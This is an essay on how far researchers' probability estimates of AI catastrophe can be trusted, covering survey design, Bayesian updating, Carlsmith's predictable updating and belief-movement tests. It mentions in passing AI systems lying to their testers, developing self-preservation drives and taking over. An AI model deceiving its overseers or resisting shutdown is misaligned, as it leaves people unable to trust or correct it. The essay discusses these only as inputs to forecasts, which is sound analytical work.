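Nobody can calculate a p(doom), so researchers have to rely partly on intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly, tried to settle their differences about when intuition works. They agreed that it requires regular patterns that a person could learn and plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters and chess players have both, but people who pick stocks usually don't, however confident they feel.

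Machine learning researchers get quick feedback on some of their predictions. They train a model, guess how well it will do and often find out within days, so their hunches about whether next year's systems will write better code are worth hearing. But no researcher has received feedback on a forecast of an AI takeover. Forecasts for the end of 2025 fit this pattern, since people with experience in AI predicted several test scores well but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

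Philip Tetlock studied experts in fields that give poor feedback. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts over about twenty years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They did worse than simple statistical rules, and specialists were no better in their own field than well-read people from other fields. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, and the experts the media favoured tended to be less accurate. These findings are a reason to be wary of the best-known p(doom) estimates, many of which come from people famous for one strong view of AI. They are weaker evidence about how well engineers can predict technology, which Tetlock did not study.

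### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody, whatever their field, can give a probability of extinction by AI that governments should act on. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, so a forecaster must be able to justify an estimate to someone who doubts it. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do that.

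A forecaster could estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers have to decide which drivers are similar, but a different choice might change their estimate by only about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

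Without suitable cases, the forecaster could calculate from an accepted theory, as astronomers do for giant asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, so they can estimate the rate of impacts larger than any yet observed. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters start from the number of computations a human brain performs and assume that general AI would need about as many. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption very shaky, and it would not show whether people could control the result.

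That leaves subjective judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons didn't help them choose between these estimates. One reason given was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

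A forecaster with no method can't justify a 1% estimate by pointing to past successes, because a good record is no evidence that the figure shouldn't be 0.0001%. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One knows the exact probability of every event. The other knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts using Brier scores, or a hundred million using another common scoring rule.

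The example is less of a problem for higher estimates. If someone assigned a 10% probability to each of a hundred unrelated events whose true probability was 1%, about one would happen instead of ten, and the mistake would be obvious. But there aren't a hundred events similar enough to an AI takeover to check a 10% estimate this way.

Shendruk (2026) makes the argument more briefly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calling a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and saying that when a famous researcher states one, only the researcher's reputation supports it.

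Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk. They support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, since others can check the results, and ask forecasters to explain their methods. They say governments should ignore surveys that merely collect researchers' estimates and report the average, which would rule out the ESPAI's headline figures.

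### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Uncertainty counts against low estimates too. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the site where the essay first appeared. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to make things worse if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

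People who decline to give a probability may still have to make decisions that depend on one. A minister ruling on the release of a powerful model, for example, must either allow it or forbid it. Allowing it makes sense only if the danger is small enough to be worth the benefits, and deciding whether it is means roughly judging a probability, even if the minister never writes it down. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which puts their own limit for optimism near 0.015%.

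They could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This principle is reasonable when applied to a ban on AI development. It has less force against a rule requiring companies to report dangerous failures, because such a rule costs them little and might prove useful at almost any level of risk. But the principle is about how governments should treat citizens, so we can't use it to work out whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%.

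They say that anyone who must use these estimates should prefer superforecasters' to AI experts', because trained forecasters usually do better. This claim doesn't fit the tournament results scored so far, in which the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

A second reader raised a problem that makes p(doom) look even less useful. It is unclear which safety efforts an estimate of the risk "without action" should leave out. The phrase has a clear meaning for an asteroid, which will arrive whatever people do. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions.

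Some of the people most worried about AI also advise against deferring to experts. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page called *But experts don't all agree about the risks*, which treats the disagreement as a sign of an immature field and therefore a reason to worry. The page tells readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves. That advice applies to researchers too, many of whom don't know the arguments well.

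### Do researchers know the arguments about AI risk?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts during a fellowship in Cambridge. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers. Most of these safety researchers had been through the same fellowship.

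Field asked how familiar they were with several terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the AI alignment problem. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

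Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows five of them.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
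| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two groups of views. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think the risks are overstated and that we can switch off a misbehaving system, and they want general AI sooner. The other group sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and puts more emphasis on safety. These are tendencies, and many respondents held a mixture of both views.

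Respondents who knew the safety terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research. If so, that would be a serious reason not to rely on the average researcher's p(doom).

In Field's data, respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Because the sample is small, the true correlation could be close to zero or nearly twice as strong. The ten or so safety researchers may have produced much of the correlation by themselves, since they knew the terms and firmly rejected the idea that the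 risks are overstated. Familiarity was hardly related to whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Even a strong link would have two possible explanations. People may be unconcerned because they haven't seen the arguments, and would worry more if they had. Or people who already find the danger plausible may read about it and learn the terms, while those who find it silly don't bother. In the second case, teaching sceptics the vocabulary would do little to change their minds.

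People choose what to learn about. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's median estimate of existential risk was already around 50% before the speakers began, ten times the median in the 2023 ESPAI.

Field's survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, but it is weak because respondents read for less than five minutes and only 87 reached the last part of the survey. A better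 test would give a random half of a large group of researchers a course on AI safety and ask both halves for their estimates some months later.

The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about some standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could also claim that worry comes from not understanding how the systems work. Field's data support that claim about as well as they support the opposite one.

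### How many independent opinions are there?

The size of the ESPAI is a weaker reason to trust its results than people often suggest, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. In the December 2024 round, 1,489 researchers estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. If their errors were unrelated, guesses that were too high and too low would largely cancel out, and the average would be very accurate. But researchers share teachers, papers and assumptions, so they may share errors too.

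Statisticians measure this with an effective number, which is how many fully independent opinions would give an equally reliable average. If n people's errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, then

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 1,489 people and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,489 ÷ 149.8, or about 10. The correlation is an assumption, because nobody can measure it without knowing the true risk, but 0.1 is modest for people in the same profession.

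| Correlation between errors | Effective number, 100 people | Effective number, 1,489 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,489 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 94 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the first hundred responses are equivalent to about nine independent opinions, and the next 1,389 add less than one more. The total can't exceed ten, however many people respond. Asking ten people from other fields, who make different mistakes, might help more than asking another ten thousand machine learning researchers.

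A large survey is still a good way to learn what researchers think. If the 2024 answers varied about as much as the 2023 answers to the general question, the margin of sampling error on the average is only about one percentage point. But if related errors make the survey only as informative as ten independent opinions, the average could easily be seven or eight points away from the true risk, and further if the errors are more strongly related.

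Researchers' answers range from 0% to more than 70%, but most could still be too high, or too low, for the same reason, so wide disagreement doesn't prove that their errors are independent. Shendruk is therefore partly right to say that combining baseless numbers yields one baseless number. Averaging usefully removes individual quirks, but it can't add evidence that none of the researchers had.

The 241 language models that put the risk at about 10% are an extreme example of agreement without independence. Julian Kauk of the University of Jena questioned them in November 2026 for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He found that their answers varied only a fifth as much as researchers' had, and that newer models' answers were even closer together than older models'.

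This result should not be counted as 241 separate votes for 10% because, as Kauk warns, the models' answers are not independent judgements. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include news reports about the ESPAI, and developers train them in similar ways. They referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. It is harder to explain by simple repetition why more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests checking whether models would still give similar answers if developers kept published estimates out of their training data.

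Since 2016, researchers have read in the news that their colleagues put the risk at 5% or 10%, and someone with no firm opinion may well repeat a familiar figure. If so, each new survey partly measures what respondents remember of earlier results.

### Who gains from high or low estimates?

Critics on the left often dismiss AI insiders' warnings as advertising. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their products could destroy humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the milder claim that such warnings can double as a sales pitch. This could be true even if every warning is sincere, because a company can profit from warnings its staff believe.

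The warnings don't seem to be mainly marketing, because the people selling AI don't give the highest estimates. In a list that Shendruk compiled, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says only that the risk is above zero, and Dario Amodei says 10–25%. The highest figures come from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (over 80%), and Yudkowsky (over 95%). But nonprofits have incentives too, since people are more likely to fund work on AI risk if they think the risk is large. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community.

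Company staff also have reasons to give low estimates. Frightening estimates make regulation more likely, and TechCentral.ie quotes a Reuters report that the biggest AI companies want less regulation or want to shape the rules themselves. The Los Angeles Times reports Coxon's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic play down how powerful their technology could be. He also said that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible to the press but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and outsiders have no good way to check it.

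Critics also ask why anyone who believes in a 10% risk of extinction would keep working for an AI company. SMARTmania describes how some insiders answered in interviews for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees aren't typical. It approached people through its own contacts, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say.

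People's opinions of AI also influence whether they enter the field. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people often go into AI because they believe it can change the world, and that this makes them readier to imagine it ending the world. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. A 2025 Pew survey cited by Portfolio found that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. People convinced that AI will probably kill everyone have a good reason to choose another career, and their absence would lower the average estimate among researchers.

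These pressures push estimates both up and down, and nobody has measured their combined effect. Talking Points Memo, in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, calls the insiders' percentages little more than late-night dormitory talk, but also criticises people who reflexively dismiss the warnings as a scare tactic. The ESPAI offers a partial check, because its respondents are anonymous and can't use their answers to impress an employer or investor. In 2023, industry researchers gave the same median estimate as academics, so working for a company doesn't seem to change the typical researcher's answer much, though this is little evidence about staff at the leading AI companies.

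## When does a change in an estimate carry information?

A change in a p(doom) estimate carries information about AI when the researcher was responding to evidence that was more likely to appear if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Probability theory lets us calculate how strong the evidence behind a change would have to be, and limits how much more worried a consistent forecaster can expect to become.

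### How much evidence a doubling takes

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the standard way to revise a probability after learning something new. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real frequencies. About 0.87% of Americans alive at the start of 2000 died during the year, so the odds that a randomly chosen American died were about 1 to 114. Suppose you learn that this person was at least 75. People of that age made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. The odds rise to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2%.

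When a researcher moves from 5% to 10%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1:9. To justify that move, the evidence must be about 2.1 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Many ordinary clues are stronger than that, including the person's age in the mortality example.

But alarming evidence can be weaker than it looks, because it may have been likely whether or not AI leads to catastrophe. Suppose testers discover that a new model lied to them about what it had done. If the chance of that discovery was 80% in a world heading for catastrophe and 60% in a world that isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.33, which raises a researcher's estimate from 5% to 6.6%. A rise to 10% would be justified if the chance in the safe world were about 38% instead of 60%.

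In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, the writer already expects terrorists to set off a nuclear bomb once every century or two, and would like to believe that an attack tomorrow wouldn't change any of his beliefs. Anyone unsure of the true rate should raise their estimate slightly after an attack, because it would be some evidence that attacks are more common than they thought. But a researcher who has long expected AI systems to deceive their testers shouldn't double their p(doom) estimate the first time one does.

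A period without a disaster is also weak evidence. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, from the same site, considers two theories about Vladimir Putin. In the first, each new type of weapon that the West gives Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike. In the second, it has no chance of doing so. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new types delivered without a strike should still give the first theory a 48.5% probability. By the same arithmetic, three new AI models that cause no catastrophe would be only slight evidence against a theory that each had a 2% chance of causing one.

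In the mortality example, people with very different starting probabilities can agree on the likelihood ratio because they can count how many of the dead were over 75. AI forecasters can't count how often models lie in worlds that later end in catastrophe, so the 80% and 60% are judgements too. Two researchers can therefore read the same test report, and one can double her estimate while the other leaves his unchanged, without either making an error in probability.

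*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If researchers do the same, their estimates will move too much in response to minor news and too little in response to major news. The likelihood ratio we infer from a shift may then be wrong even when the shift is in the right direction.

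An outsider who borrows a researcher's likelihood ratio may count the same evidence twice. If you read the report about the lying model last week and have already become more worried, a researcher's rise from 5% to 10% because of that report gives you little reason to become more worried again. You would learn more from a rise based on confidential results, provided that you trust the researcher.

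### Why a consistent forecaster can't expect to become more worried

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee described how the people who tried witches reasoned. If the accused had led a wicked life, she was guilty. If she had led a good life, that proved her guilt as well, because witches pretend to be virtuous. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses the story to introduce a rule about evidence: if one result would make you more confident of something, the opposite result must make you less confident, and the possible changes must balance. For catastrophe, with a test that can turn out well or badly:

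P(catastrophe) = P(bad result) × P(catastrophe after a bad result) + P(good result) × P(catastrophe after a good result)

Suppose a researcher's p(doom) is 5% and she is waiting for the results of a safety test. She gives a 20% chance to a bad result, which would raise her estimate to 13%, and an 80% chance to a good one, which would lower it to 3%. The weighted average is 0.20 × 13% + 0.80 × 3%, or 5%. If it had come out at 8%, her estimate should have been 8% before the test, because she already had all the information used in the calculation.

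This limits how likely she can think it is that her estimate will ever double. Let *q* be that chance, and imagine stopping the clock the first time her estimate reaches 10%. In the cases where it gets there, it is at least 10%. In the others it ends up somewhere lower, but it can't be below zero. All these cases together must average 5%:

5% ≥ *q* × 10% + (1 − *q*) × 0%

So *q* is at most 50%. By the same reasoning, she has at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 20%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. In general, the limit is the present estimate divided by the higher one. Her chance of reaching 10% is the full 50% only if she expects her estimate to fall to zero whenever it doesn't reach 10%. If she expects it to end at 3% in those cases, the chance is 29%.

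The same limit applies to downward changes for people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 95% gives survival a 5% chance. Falling to 90% would double that, so they can consistently give at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever fall that far.

The balance applies to the average change, so a forecaster may still know which direction the next change will probably take. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe by the end of 2036 at 10%, spread evenly over ten years. If nothing happens for five years, and they learn nothing else, their estimate for the remaining five should be a little over 5%. The estimate will probably drift down, but there is a small chance that a catastrophe sends it to 100%. If in 2031 they still give 10% for the same date, they think the risk in the remaining years is almost twice what their original estimate implied.

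For the same reason, a slow climb over several years doesn't prove that a researcher is handling evidence badly. Some people on LessWrong tell anyone whose worry about AI keeps growing to "just update all the way", meaning to jump straight to where the trend seems to be leading. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on the same forum, pushes back against that advice. The researcher may be updating too slowly, but the estimate may also be rising gradually because a likely danger keeps failing to go away.

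### Carlsmith on fear that people can see coming

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, noticed that many people become much more worried about AI whenever a better system comes out. That makes sense if the system surprised them. But in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) argues that people who expected the improvement should have been worried beforehand. He includes himself among those who weren't worried enough.

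He asks readers to suppose that they give an 80% chance to GPT-6, then still years away, being "scary smart". If it is, they will put doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10%, or 42%. Someone who can't yet imagine how such a system would feel might guess only 20% for the frightening case, and so arrive at 18%. If they then meet the system and jump to 50%, they have contradicted themselves, and in principle somebody could make money from them. They would have agreed in advance to sell, for $30, a ticket paying $100 in the event of doom, because they expected it to be worth $20 if GPT-6 turned out scary smart. By the time the sale went through, they would value it at $50. (As with other bets on the apocalypse, we have to imagine that somebody could pay out.)

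Carlsmith made a similar mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implies a risk of about 8% if such AI exists. When he imagined actually facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be more scared than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. In 2021 he should have given such a large rise less than an even chance. He considers whether he had received enough worrying evidence to justify the change or was "just wrong".

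Sceptics waiting for a particular kind of evidence can check their estimates in the same way. Carlsmith describes someone who will stay below 0.1% until the argument for doom appears in a journal like *Nature*. If this person thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, and would raise their estimate above 1% after reading it, that possibility alone requires their current estimate to be above 0.1%.

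A later, more frightened estimate may be worse than the earlier one. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate at home. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the later estimate is a judgement call. He usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and says that a calmer reaction than he expected should count too. Trusting the future self seems right when they will have new information, but less so when a familiar danger has only become more vivid.

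He also thinks some people with low estimates can reasonably expect to become more worried. In an example from Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign saying so after one mile. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. Many AI sceptics may be in a similar position, because they think powerful AI is likely and probably safe. But the missing sign justifies only a rise from 8% to 10%, so you would need some other reason to jump to 50%.

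Carlsmith would still rather people said "oops" and moved to the better number than kept an old estimate to look consistent. Off-the-cuff answers deserve some leniency too. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10^50 and, a second later, one in 10^40, without having learned anything new. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time, so their estimates swing as they focus on different considerations.

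When someone raises an estimate to correct an old mistake, the new estimate may well be more accurate, but the increase doesn't show that the world has become more dangerous. Such a correction is one likely explanation when researchers become more worried after a new model performs about as well as they had predicted.

### Testing for too much movement

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that could, with enough data, show whether forecasters change their minds too much. It doesn't require anyone to know what the evidence was or what the right probability would have been. They measure two things, writing probabilities as numbers from 0 to 1:

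movement = the sum of the squared changes in the estimate

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. A consistent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the forecaster will eventually learn the answer, uncertainty will fall to zero, so the expected movement from now on is *p*(1 − *p*).

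The expected squared change in an estimate equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Let *p* be today's estimate and *x* tomorrow's, which must average *p*. The expected squared change is then the average of *x*² minus *p*². Uncertainty is *p* − *p*² today and *x* − *x*² tomorrow, so its expected fall is *p* − *p*² minus the average of *x* − *x*². Since *x* averages *p*, the *p* and *x* terms cancel, which also leaves the average of *x*² minus *p*².

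Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%.

| Tosses | Estimate of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

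Suppose a researcher's p(doom) goes 5%, 10%, 5%, 10%, 5%. Each change is 0.05, which squares to 0.0025, so the four changes add up to a movement of 0.01. That is about a fifth of the total movement we would expect by the time the question is settled, but the researcher's uncertainty is still 0.0475, the same as at the start.

One sequence like this is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that a forecaster is inconsistent. The equality only holds on average, and a consistent forecaster will sometimes move a lot without becoming more certain, like the person who saw heads and then tails. A consistent researcher at 5% can have up to a 50% chance of reaching 10%. The chance of then returning to 5% can be as high as 95%, because the estimated chance of survival would rise from 90% to 95%, and 90/95 is about 95%. Two rises and two falls can therefore have a probability of up to 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.50 ×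 0.95, or about 22%. Longer runs are harder to explain this way. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent forecaster has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

Under the simplest limit that Augenblick and Rabin derive, it would take a movement (the sum of squared changes) of at least 0.95 to conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that a single forecaster who starts at 5% is inconsistent. That is equivalent to 380 moves of five percentage points each. Augenblick and Rabin consider their limits for single sequences very conservative. It is even harder to show that a forecaster has moved too little, since a consistent forecaster may go for years without learning anything important.

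Rounding further weakens the case against our researcher. If her true estimate moved back and forth between 7% and 8%, and she rounded to the nearest 5%, she would report exactly this sequence, with 25 times the movement of her real beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin found in simulations that rounding usually has only a small effect, but the problem is probably larger here because p(doom) estimates are often low and people tend to choose round numbers.

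The test works better with many sequences. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events in tournaments between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than fall in uncertainty. In a sports betting market, they found that movement and the fall in uncertainty were about equal after they removed very rapid price changes. Brown and Chan applied the test to Americans' wage expectations in *How Much Can I Make?* (2025) and found movement more than five times the fall in uncertainty. So ordinary people's estimates can be very jumpy, and even tournament forecasters' estimates are somewhat jumpy.

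The p(doom) histories of a thousand researchers would all concern the same event, so they wouldn't provide a thousand independent tests. The estimates might rise and fall together whenever the news changed. It would be better to follow the same researchers' forecasts on hundreds of unrelated questions with known answers. Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. If a researcher's short-term forecasts jump too much, that is some reason to discount jumps in their p(doom).

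Frequent small changes aren't suspicious in themselves. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses the same mathematics to show that someone who starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time will make 2,500 moves on average before reaching 0% or 100%. From 5%, the average is 475. One reply to the post points out that the number depends heavily on how evidence arrives. If nobody learns anything until a takeover happens or ten years have passed, a person starting at 50% will lower their estimate by about a tenth of a point in a typical week. Either way, a one-point rise reported in an interview carries little information.

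### Has AI become more dangerous, or just closer?

Even a perfectly rational rise in p(doom) can have two quite different causes. Provided that a takeover can't happen without sufficiently capable AI, the risk by a given date is:

P(takeover by the date) = P(capable enough AI exists by the date) × P(takeover by the date if it exists)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AI capable of taking over will exist by 2035, and a 20% chance that it will take over if it does exist. Her overall estimate of takeover is then 6%. If AI improves faster than she expected and she raises the first probability to 60%, her overall estimate doubles to 12%, though she has learned nothing about how dangerous such AI is.

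| What the researcher learned | Capable AI exists | Takeover if it exists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting point | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| it will probably come sooner | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| it is harder to control | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| it will probably come sooner, but is easier to control | 60% | 10% | 6% |

In the last row, she has changed her mind substantially about both things, and her p(doom) hasn't moved.

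A rise caused only by faster progress still carries information about the risk of takeover by 2035, and a government might need to act sooner because of it. But faster progress alone could raise this researcher's total to at most 20%, even if capable AI were certain to exist by then. The same kind of limit helps explain Carlsmith's change of mind. His 2021 numbers implied a risk of about 8% if advanced AI existed by 2070, so faster progress alone could not have raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He must have become more worried about what the AI would do or whether people could control it.

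In practice the two probabilities affect each other. If capable AI comes sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, and the AI has more time to take over before the deadline. A researcher may have good reason to raise both probabilities after AI makes a surprising advance in mathematics or programming, but she should be able to explain why she raised the chance of takeover too.

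### A checklist for a shift in a group's estimate

When a group of researchers' median or average estimate rises, five questions help show whether the rise carries new information about the risk of an AI takeover.

1. Did the same people answer both times? If a survey team questions different researchers each time, the average can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of a group of a hundred say 2% and half say 12%, for an average of 7%. If twenty of the calmer people don't reply the next time, the average rises to 8.25%.

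2. Did they answer the same question? The event, the conditions and the answer format have to match, and so does the deadline. "Within ten years" covers a different period each time someone asks it, so a fixed date such as the end of 2036 is better, as long as readers remember that the risk by a fixed date should shrink as quiet years pass.

3. Can they identify the evidence that changed their minds? It should have appeared between the two answers. They should also be able to describe a result that would have lowered their estimates, and explain why the result they saw was less likely if AI is safe. A model that performs about as well as they had predicted doesn't justify much of a rise.

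4. Did they judge the evidence separately? Suppose three researchers at 5% each find a different, unrelated piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Someone who learned of all three could multiply the ratios and go from 5% to about 33%. But if all three researchers read the same report, or two of them simply followed the third, there is only one piece of evidence, and it justifies going to 10%.

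5. Which part of the estimate moved? Researchers should give separate probabilities for capable enough AI existing by the date and for takeover if it does, both before and after the change. They should also mention any change in how they reason. In *My P(doom) is 17.42*, for example, a forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum explains that new evidence raised the estimate only modestly, and that most of the increase came from giving more weight to the forecaster's own view of the arguments. A reader can then treat only the modest part as a response to something that happened in the world.

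## What has moved researchers' estimates so far?

Faster AI progress has changed researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive much more than their estimates of how dangerous it will be. Several famous scientists have publicly expressed more worry since 2023, mainly because they expect powerful AI sooner. The median p(doom) in the large surveys has risen once, at the end of 2024, and a modest change in who replied could explain that rise.

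### Earlier dates and the same 5%

In every round of the ESPAI, AI Impacts has asked when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that machines outdo people at every task. It has also asked when there will be a 50% chance that machines outdo people in every occupation.

| Round | 50% chance for every task | Years away at the time | 50% chance for every occupation |
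|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The 2059 estimate comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The later paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives 2060 for the same survey round, so people usually describe the next move as a 13-year jump.

Researchers' forecasts did not move steadily closer. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks hardly changed and the date for occupations moved 28 years later. *Thousands of AI Authors* also compares forecasts for 18 narrower abilities that AI Impacts asked about in 2016. For 15 of them, respondents in the later rounds gave more distant dates than the 2016 respondents did.

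Nearly all the shift towards earlier dates came after the summer of 2022. In the fourteen months before the October 2023 survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, scientists signed two widely publicised letters about AI safety, and governments began to discuss regulation. Question wording can't explain the shift, because even the respondents whose version of the question tends to produce later dates put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

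Researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and again in 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

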